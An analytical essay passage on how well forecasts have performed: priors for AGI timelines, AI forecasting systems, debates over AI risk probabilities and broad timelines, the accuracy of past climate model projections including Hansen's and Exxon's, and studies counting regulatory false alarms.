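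However, this 12% is probably too high for a calculation that uses only the record. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson points out that the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have given much lower figures. The early answers also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance for the first ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. (After 70 years the choice between months and years hardly matters, since counting in months gives 12.5% for the next ten years.)

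### Davidson's correction

Davidson keeps the basic method but replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success we would have given the first year of research before it began. He chose it by looking at several reference classes. These included 11 successful projects in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics, each estimated to have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He found all of these comparisons fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

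If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *k* years is

P = *k* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *k*)

This assumes Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. With *N* = 2, the formula is Laplace's rule. The table shows its results for the first ten years of research and the ten years after 2026.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, as judged in 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 years of failure |
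|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Past failures to build AGI should lower the estimate much more for someone who thought it would be easy than for someone who always expected it to take centuries. If the starting estimate is a 1/300 chance per year, seventy years of failure lower the ten-year estimate only from 3.2% to 2.6%. A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade must therefore be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard, and has to defend that belief on grounds other than the failed attempts.

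The estimate also depends on the start date. Davidson mostly estimated the chance of AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, he got 8.9% by counting from 1956. Someone could argue that serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, which raises the figure to 12%. Counting could also start in about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, which gives 3.3%. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting from then gives 0.22%.

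This last figure is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in a modern laboratory. When Davidson gave ancient years less weight, based on population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure rose to between 4% and 5%. So a very early start date roughly halves the estimate but doesn't make it negligible.

Changing what counts as an attempt makes more difference. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when each attempt was a calendar year. It doubled to 8% when each attempt was a 1% increase in the total work researchers had ever done on AI, because the field was growing quickly and many such increases would occur before 2036. When each attempt was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, the estimate was 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a late start date.

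The computation figure also depends on future spending. He assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his lower scenario and $100 billion in his higher one. With his central settings, before he considered a late start date, the two scenarios gave 7% and 13%. Cotra's much higher spending forecasts have held up well so far, so the $100 million scenario now looks far too low.

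Davidson combined all this into an estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He said he chose the weights by intuition. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to his report, called the approach "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut first trial with a probability of its own. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact 8%, but the lesson about failures holds for any first-trial probability in the table.

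A bigger problem is that Davidson deliberately left out how close researchers seem to be to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems then were far less capable. By late 2026 the same omission may well make them too low.

To raise the probability of AGI within ten years from 12% to 50%, a planner needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. Starting from 2.6%, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely. Current AI systems might be evidence that strong, since one would hardly expect to see them in a typical decade of the past 70 years. But Simon and Minsky also thought the programs of their day were strong evidence, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why this decade's successes mean more.

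### Does the old record apply to new forecasts?

One reason to give the old failures less weight is that forecasters now use different methods. Simon gave his opinion in a banquet speech, whereas today's forecasters use surveys of thousands of researchers, public forecasting platforms, models of computing power and measured trends. Sarma and colleagues note that most of these methods now give earlier dates than they used to, and think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but less than if the methods were independent, because people who use different methods still watch the same AI systems improve and read each other's forecasts.

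New methods are not necessarily better, and Sarma and colleagues also say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration. A planner who doubts a method should therefore give its forecasts less weight, but not ignore them. Suppose today's experts are equally likely to be good or useless. Good experts say "soon" 60% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it is false, while useless ones say it 60% of the time either way. On average, experts would then say "soon" in 37.5% of the cases where it is false, so hearing them say it would raise a 10% prior to about 15%. If they were certainly good, the prior would rise to 31%.

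Another difficulty is that every forecast of a technology's first arrival fails until one succeeds. Suppose experts predict every decade that a technology is about to arrive, and it arrives in the eighth. Someone who always bet against them would be right seven times out of eight, but unprepared when the technology came.

Predictions of a technology can fail repeatedly before it arrives, but this gives the forecasters little support, because predictions of a technology that never arrives also fail repeatedly. People could predict a perpetual motion machine every decade and fail every time, and their record would look just like the record for a technology that was about to work. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at the technology itself. The failures do count against the experts' ability to pick the right decade.

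### Forecasters who are good at other questions

Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, so a planner who relies on track records has to use records from other subjects. Skill in those subjects may not carry over to AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

The same problem now arises with AI forecasting systems. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Most of the best are specialised systems from start-ups such as FutureSearch, but general-purpose models are only about six months behind. A planner who once had to pay thousands of dollars and wait weeks for a team of superforecasters can now get answers of similar quality much more easily.

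The questions that matter most for preparing are conditional. A government wants to know how the risk would change if it adopted a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems did significantly worse than on standard ones. The institute's experts thought the systems had probably improved since then, but were still behind the best superforecasters.

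Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. Suppose a forecaster says the economy will probably be bad if the opposition wins the next election. This could be because the opposition would damage the economy, or because a bad economy would help the opposition win. The institute is testing whether AI systems can tell the difference by having them forecast events in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a country. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the results may show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from one kind of question to another.

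AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Some experts told him that these underestimates may be one big mistake rather than many separate ones, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. On this view, forecasters' estimates were too low from 2022 to 2026 and will probably be better later. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, where people who reasoned from big ideas about scaling have done better.

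A planner who accepts the second explanation should give less weight to superforecasters' late dates for AGI, but it would be a mistake to move every date earlier, because several forecasts of how much AI would help with real work were too high. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem either. According to the institute's experts, the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what fast progress would lead to.

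Alexander is more hopeful about how accurate forecasts could become. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI forecasters will far surpass people at about 70%, though they were still slightly behind the best humans when he wrote it. He thinks some long-range questions may be more predictable than they look. Someone who understood AI and economics perfectly might be almost certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, while nobody could be that sure of the result of a close football match.

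That may be true, but nobody has shown that any forecaster, human or AI, has the necessary understanding. Alexander's ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to forecast those events. Until someone does this, good results on questions that resolve within months are only weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

### Are some probabilities too unreliable to use?

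Some critics think governments should not use certain forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can justify estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction well enough for a government to impose burdensome restrictions because of them. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

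They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI there are no similar past cases to count and no reliable theory from which to calculate the risk. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly argues that people with very different priors will reach about the same estimate given enough data on asteroids, but may go on disagreeing about a catastrophe without precedent.

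The estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter gave close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

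Track records can't settle this disagreement, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating a tiny risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and a forecaster G, who also knows it but never gives a number below 1%, even for a risk of one in a million. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

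These figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions in the example. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough. No person could realistically answer that many, although an AI forecaster might. A good record on ordinary questions is still almost no help in judging whether someone's 1% should be 0.01%.

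One reader replied that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader's objection seems right, because a government that decides against a restriction is also relying on a judgment about the risk, even if nobody writes it down as a number.

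Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this reply. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, while people who want to leave things alone do not. That is a respectable principle about how governments should treat their citizens, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the numbers. Someone who gave more weight to protecting people from harm could agree that the numbers are unreliable and still reject the principle.

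Grossi (2025), by contrast, argues that if we have no reason to favour one possibility over another, the chance of an AI catastrophe is higher than we might first suggest. But he also thinks that uncertainty about which options there are and which states of the world are possible affects any estimate. Estimates that treat all possibilities as equally likely tend to have the same weakness as Laplace's rule, because they can change when someone divides up the possibilities differently.

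The argument against extinction probabilities is much weaker when applied to timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill in predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, but worry that the milestones may not mean much. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think are little evidence of whether AI could even replace workers. An AGI date falls somewhere between extinction and these milestones, since we can score forecasts of the steps towards AGI but people still disagree about what it is.

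### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. By transformative AI he means roughly a system that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress.

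Part of his argument is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must believe that equally smart people who give dates outside it are very unlikely to be right, even though those people probably see things more clearly about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields and know things that no single person can judge.

Ord adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. When he wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this slightly undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than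 "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

Ord also has reasons for a wide range that don't depend on other people's opinions, several of which Wiblin (2026) summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one or ten more layers of ability remain after that. Even if the trend in METR's time horizons continued perfectly, nobody could say what length of task corresponds to AGI. Companies may also be unable to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. These arguments support giving substantial weight to late dates, but Ord's median is still 2038, and he says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

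One objection is that disagreement alone shouldn't make everyone's range equally wide. If some experts have better evidence, a planner should give them more weight, and the right range may be fairly narrow. In November 2026, for example, METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to move its dates much earlier. A planner who had adopted Ord's wide range in the spring would need to decide how much to narrow it, and couldn't do that just by counting how many experts disagree. Ord could fairly reply that METR's evidence was partly secret and concerned one company, so it was a poor reason for outsiders to become confident.

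People can also accept Ord's argument and still disagree about the next few years. Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also spread their dates over many decades, but their answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts have different targets, but a government that had to be ready by 2031 would plan very differently depending on which it believed. Ord would object if that government simply picked the date it liked better. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also find no eruption credible.

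## Were the climate scientists' warnings accurate?

Climate scientists predicted the rise in the world's average temperature well. Most of the old projections that researchers have since checked came close to what happened, including some from the early 1970s, when the world did not seem to be warming. Forecasts of how much fuel people would burn and what else they would release into the air were much less accurate.

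### Three famous warnings

In 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee gave President Lyndon Johnson a long report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. Five scientists led by Roger Revelle wrote its chapter on carbon dioxide (CO2). They estimated that burning coal, oil and gas would raise the amount of CO2 in the air by 14% to 30% by 2000. They got the low figure by assuming that fuel use would stop growing, and the high one by assuming that it would grow by 5% a year. In their other calculations they used an increase of 25%, based on a United Nations forecast of energy demand.

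The Bay Planning Coalition (2015) calls this estimate on target because CO2 rose by 15.5%. But that figure seems to count from 1965, while Revelle's group counted from the 19th century. The estimate looks even more accurate when measured from the group's own starting point. CO2 was at about 290 parts per million in the mid-19th century and about 320 in 1965, so a further 15.5% rise would take it to about 370 by 2000, a total rise of roughly 27%.

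Revelle's group was much less sure what the extra CO2 would do. It calculated that a 25% increase could warm the air near the ground by 0.6°C to 4°C, and thought this range was probably too high. The world had also cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960 while CO2 was rising. The scientists wrote that "we cannot make a useful prediction" about the size or nature of the effect on climate, but hoped computer models would make one possible within two or three years. They therefore forecast CO2 accurately and warned that the climate might change, but made no firm forecast of warming.

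In 1979, the National Academy of Sciences published *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, usually called the Charney report after its chairman, Jule Charney. Nine scientists met for five days to estimate how much the planet would warm if CO2 doubled. Their best estimate was about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. This is the warming once the climate has fully adjusted, which scientists call climate sensitivity.

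Their reasoning was mostly physics. CO2 absorbs heat that the ground gives off, so adding CO2 warms the lower air. Warmer air contains more water vapour, which also absorbs heat and adds to the warming. Charney's group looked for effects that might cancel this out, such as more low cloud, and found none strong enough. The group also warned that the oceans could absorb heat and delay the warming by several decades, so people might not notice much until a large change was already unavoidable.

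The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* checks Charney's estimate that doubling CO2 would eventually cause 3°C of warming against the next four decades. CO2 rose by about 21% and the temperature by about 0.66°C, which is consistent with about 2.5°C of warming per doubling. This is encouraging but only a rough check, because the oceans had not finished warming after 40 years, and other gases and pollution also affected the temperature.

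The warning reached the public on 23 June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to a US Senate committee. His model's results featured prominently in the hearing and are now the projections people argue about most, because they gave specific temperatures for the following decades and some were clearly too high.

### Testing 17 projections

A climate projection can go wrong in two ways. The model may misjudge how strongly the climate responds to a given push, or people may give the climate a different push from the one the modellers assumed. Scientists call the push forcing. It is a change in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, caused by something such as greenhouse gases, air pollution or a volcanic eruption, and they measure it in watts per square metre. For CO2 alone, a common formula is

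ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the later one. Doubling CO2 gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre.

The fullest test of past projections is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future CO2, and found 14 projections in 11 papers, the earliest from 1970. Adding the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, brought the total to 17. They also scored a projection from the IPCC's 2007 report, but left it out of the main results because ten years of data were too few.

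They compared each projection with observed temperatures from the year of publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. In one test they simply compared how fast the world was supposed to warm with how fast it did. In the other they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as the warming for a doubling of CO2:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

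If the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the formula gives 1.85°C per doubling. A model that projected 0.75°C of warming from 1.5 watts also gives 1.85°C. It fails the first test because it projected 50% too much warming, but it passes the second because the warming it projected per watt matched what happened.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. Fourteen of the 17 were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero.

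Noisy data make that test fairly easy to pass, so Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no more accurate than a forecast of no change scores 0. The average was 0.69 on both tests. The table shows some of the individual scores.

| Projection | Period tested | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
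| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
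| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The early projections are the most impressive because scientists could not have made them by extending a recent trend. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so extending that trend would have predicted more cooling. They based their projections on physics instead, and the warming they projected later occurred.

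However, some of these projections were right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the air would adjust to forcing at once, without the oceans slowing it down, so they projected too much warming for a given amount of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made their forcing too low and roughly cancelled the first error. Mitchell's projection is the clearest example, with one of the best scores for warming over time and one of the worst for warming per unit of forcing.

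Three of the 17 projections also come from Hansen's 1988 model, and many of the others share the same basic physics, so their successes and failures are not independent. The projections cover only global average temperature. Charney's group said in 1979 that it could not predict how particular regions would change, and a good record on the global average doesn't show that anyone could predict regional changes.

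### Hansen's 1988 forecast

Hansen's group gave three scenarios because it didn't know how much people would emit. Scenario A had high emissions, scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and the group called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". By 2017 the world had warmed more than in scenario C and less than in scenario B, which projected about 54% too much warming.

Much of this error came from the assumed emissions. Forcing in scenario B rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because Hansen's group expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial chemicals that include the old refrigerants. The group's CO2 figures were close. Scenario B's warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

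But emissions don't explain all of the excess warming. If forcing was 27% too high and warming was 54% too high, the model still warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). Part of this gap arises because models report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the sea, which makes the models look about 7% too warm. That leaves an excess of around 13%, well within the uncertainty. So the model's physics was nearly right, though the model was probably a little too sensitive.

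Gavin Schmidt, who worked on the study with Hausfather, defends the correction in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). He argues that emissions depend on how people behave, so errors in predicting them should not count against a model of the atmosphere. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied in the comments that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He also reposted an earlier comment in which he accepted that nobody could have predicted emissions accurately. But he complained there that Schmidt had defended Hansen's forecast and four later IPCC forecasts as right, even though they were inconsistent with one another.

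Both have a point, because they are judging different things. Anyone who used scenario B in 1988 to plan for the temperature in 2017 would have planned for too much warming, whatever the reason. But a government deciding whether to cut emissions needed to know how much warming a given amount of gas would cause, and Hansen's model estimated that well. According to one of Schmidt's readers, forcing grew more slowly partly because governments limited the refrigerants by treaty and the Soviet Union collapsed, and it would be unfair to blame a climate model for missing either event.

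The correction also has limits, as Gavin Schmidt acknowledges. Dividing by forcing works only if forcing changes fairly steadily. In scenario C, forcing stops rising after 2000, but the model keeps warming as its oceans catch up with the earlier rise. This makes the warming per unit of forcing look far too high, which is why scenario C fails the second test while A and B, which use the same model, pass.

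### What Exxon's scientists expected

Scientists at the oil company Exxon expected about as much warming as other climate scientists did, even though Exxon had an interest in predicting less. This makes it less likely that climate scientists predicted warming because they cared about the environment or wanted funding.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal ExxonMobil documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these, from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections. The company's own scientists produced 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and took the rest from other people's work. Supran and colleagues then applied Hausfather's two tests, using temperatures up to 2019.

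Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, and 12 were consistent with it per unit of forcing. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same as academic and government models within the margin of error. The average skill score was 0.67 on both tests. The best projection, from 1985, scored 0.99 on warming over time. The earliest, from 1977, projected too much warming and scored worse than a forecast of no change on warming per unit of forcing. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years, which Supran and colleagues judge accurate.

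In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the public that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". The company had by then been reporting such predictions for about 20 years.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in them, which is a reason to read their account of Exxon's motives with some care. This matters less for the scores, because the projections come from Exxon's own documents and the tests are the ones Hausfather used. Exxon's researchers worked with academics and relied on the same physics, so their agreement with other scientists is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is still good evidence that scientists did not make these forecasts because they wanted them to be true.

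### The case for predicting no change

The most direct challenge to climate forecasts came from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong and the physicist Willie Soon. They argued that a forecast is useful only if it beats a simple rule, and that the right rule for climate is to predict no change. *Benchmark forecasts for climate change* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2008) gave two main reasons for this choice. The climate has many interacting causes, and scientists disagreed about how much each one mattered. Ice cores also show that temperatures rose and fell irregularly over 800,000 years, so a recent trend might not last.

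Green, Armstrong and Soon tested their simple rule on temperatures from 1850 to 2007, using each year's temperature as the forecast for every year up to a century later. The average error was 0.18°C after 20 years and 0.24°C after 50. In a revised paper, *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), they wrote that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers much because the rule was already so accurate.

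They then compared the no-change rule with the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year. From 1992 to 2008, the IPCC's errors were 98% as large as the rule's on one set of surface temperatures and 182% as large on satellite data. When they restarted both methods from each year, the IPCC's errors were 16% smaller than the rule's on the surface data and 5% smaller on the satellite data. They acknowledged that 17 years was too short for a proper test, so they also applied the IPCC's rate to the years from 1851 to 1975. Its errors were then more than seven times as large as the rule's.

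That last result comes from testing a forecast that no climate scientist would have made. The IPCC expected 0.03°C a year because people were burning enormous amounts of fuel. Green and colleagues applied that rate to the years from 1860 to 1940, which gives 2.4°C of warming. But by Revelle's estimate, fuel burning had raised CO2 by only about 4% before 1940. Even with Charney's 3°C for a doubling, a 4% rise would eventually cause less than 0.2°C of warming, so there was little reason for temperatures to rise quickly.

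The averages for the no-change rule have the same problem, because most of the years they cover came before the large rise in CO2. A rule that works while forcing is small can fail once forcing grows. The largest of the rule's 10,750 errors, 1.08°C, was for 1998, near the end of the record.

Green and colleagues made their own forecast that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. That forecast has already failed, because 2024 was more than 0.5°C warmer than 2008 in the main surface temperature records.

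Over longer records, the models also did better than a forecast of no change. Such a forecast scores zero by definition, and all 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested scored above zero on warming over time. The IPCC's 1990 projection, which it updated in 1992, scored 0.63 by 2017. Two projections that Exxon's researchers published in 2003 scored 0.56 and 0.72 by 2019, though scores over such short periods are uncertain.

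Green and colleagues were right that forecasters should have to beat a simple rule and that the IPCC's figure of 0.03°C a year was too high. The world warmed by 0.66°C in the 40 years after the Charney report, or about 0.017°C a year. A forecast at the IPCC's rate would have been 0.54°C too high over that period, an error almost as large as the 0.66°C from assuming no change. They also pointed out that policymakers need forecasts of the effects of warming and of whether a policy will help, which an accurate temperature forecast does not provide. But they were wrong to advise, in 2008, abandoning the "apparently hopeless task" of forecasting climate change.

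### Forecasts that failed

Some climate scientists got the physics wrong. In 1971 Rasool and Schneider projected far too little warming, mainly because they left out how the upper atmosphere adjusts to extra CO2 and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Stephen Schneider pointed out the problem himself in 1975, and his 1981 projection with Starley Thompson scored 0.76. Researchers could correct this mistake without waiting decades to compare the projection with measured temperatures.

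Mistakes about how much CO2 people would emit were more common. Most of the projections in Hausfather's study put CO2 levels too high, in some cases by as much as 40 parts per million, and a few had CO2 rising twice as fast as it did. Charney's group wrote that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Fuel use grew more slowly, and by 2019 CO2 was only about a fifth higher than in 1979.

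Campaigners have made worse mistakes about how people would behave. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought humanity was outgrowing the Earth's resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in ten years. Ehrlich chose the metals and the dates, and all five became cheaper. Green and colleagues use the bet as a warning against people who insist the future will be different from the past. The warning is fair for forecasts like Ehrlich's, which depended on how miners, manufacturers and inventors would respond to high prices, but it has little bearing on how much heat CO2 absorbs. People who count every failed environmental prediction against climate science are using too broad a reference class.

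The inaccurate projections erred in both directions. Three of the 17 showed too little warming over time and four showed too much. Of the 16 from Exxon, four showed too little and two showed too much. NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right* reports that Hausfather's team found no systematic error in either direction. Some critics argue that climate scientists have been too cautious and have played down the danger. That may still be true of other things, such as melting ice or extreme weather, which these tests do not cover.

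Forecasts of effects such as sea level rise were much rougher. In 1965 Revelle's group calculated that melting the Antarctic ice cap, which would raise the sea by about 400 feet, would take 4,000 years on one assumption and 400 on another. The group presented these figures as illustrations rather than predictions, but they show how little anyone could say about sea level when the CO2 forecast was already quite good.

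### Why people could check these forecasts

People could measure the cause of the warming. From 1958, instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole recorded the CO2 in the air, taking some 15,000 measurements in about five years. These showed that CO2 rose by 1.36% between 1958 and 1963, which was about half of what people had released by burning fuel. Anyone who doubted a projection could compare its CO2 figures with the real ones each year. The correction for forcing is also justified, because Hausfather's team could compare each modeller's recorded assumptions with estimates of what had happened.

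Scientists also understood how CO2 causes warming. By 1979 they had tested their calculations of how gases absorb heat against laboratory measurements, and Charney's group was fairly confident that it knew the direct heating from a doubling of CO2 to within 25%. Most of the remaining uncertainty was about clouds, water vapour and the oceans. Because the mechanism was understood, critics could challenge a particular step, as Schneider did with his own work, instead of relying on their general impression of the forecaster.

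Finally, temperature changes gradually, whereas a country either tests a nuclear weapon or does not. Each year's temperature gives a little evidence about a forecast of 0.2°C of warming per decade, and after a few decades we can see whether the forecast was right, slightly too high or badly wrong. Hansen's scenario B, for example, was 54% too warm, but it would have counted as correct if the question had been only whether the world would warm.

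The warnings took a long time to check because temperatures vary a good deal from year to year. Seventeen years after the IPCC's 1992 projection, Green and colleagues could still find a test in which it did no better than a forecast of no change. The senators who heard Hansen in 1988 had to decide mainly from the CO2 measurements and the physics, because most of the track record that now supports climate models did not exist yet.

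## How have other warnings about technology turned out?

Climate scientists' forecasts of global temperature largely came true, but they are only one example. People have also warned about pesticides, vaccines, food additives, genetic engineering and computer bugs, and some of these warnings were wrong. Researchers who have tried to count the false alarms get very different totals, mainly because they define the term differently.

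### Four false alarms out of 88

Critics of the precautionary principle say that it leads governments to regulate risks that are tiny or don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) investigated this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched for cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases, most of them from a handful of publications.

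They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. Where possible, they relied on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists the verdict on every case, and the table gives the totals.

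| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not do so in people. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after worrying results in animals, and were slow to approve the treatment for other foods. The World Health Organization has since concluded that irradiated food is safe.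 In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant extra corn because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest.

The blight did return that year, but it did much less damage than in 1970, probably because the weather was different. So in this case Hansen and colleagues counted a real but overestimated danger as a false alarm. They counted acid rain as a real risk. Critics had claimed that it posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or crops, but a federal review found damage to some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, though no known harm to most others. That classification is fair, but people who complain about overregulation often mean that a government spent too much on a small danger, and sorting risks into real and unreal doesn't show whether it did.

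Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the study an excellent idea but argues that it labels many highly uncertain risks as real. He says it treats regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical links between a product and a disease as known causes. He also objects to counting a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, which doesn't show that the contamination could hurt anyone. Researchers using such criteria could find very few false alarms even if there were many.

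Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting is partly subjective and that others might do it differently. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and they remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare. This doesn't really answer Cox, because a transparent criterion can still be a bad one. For example, they list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts.

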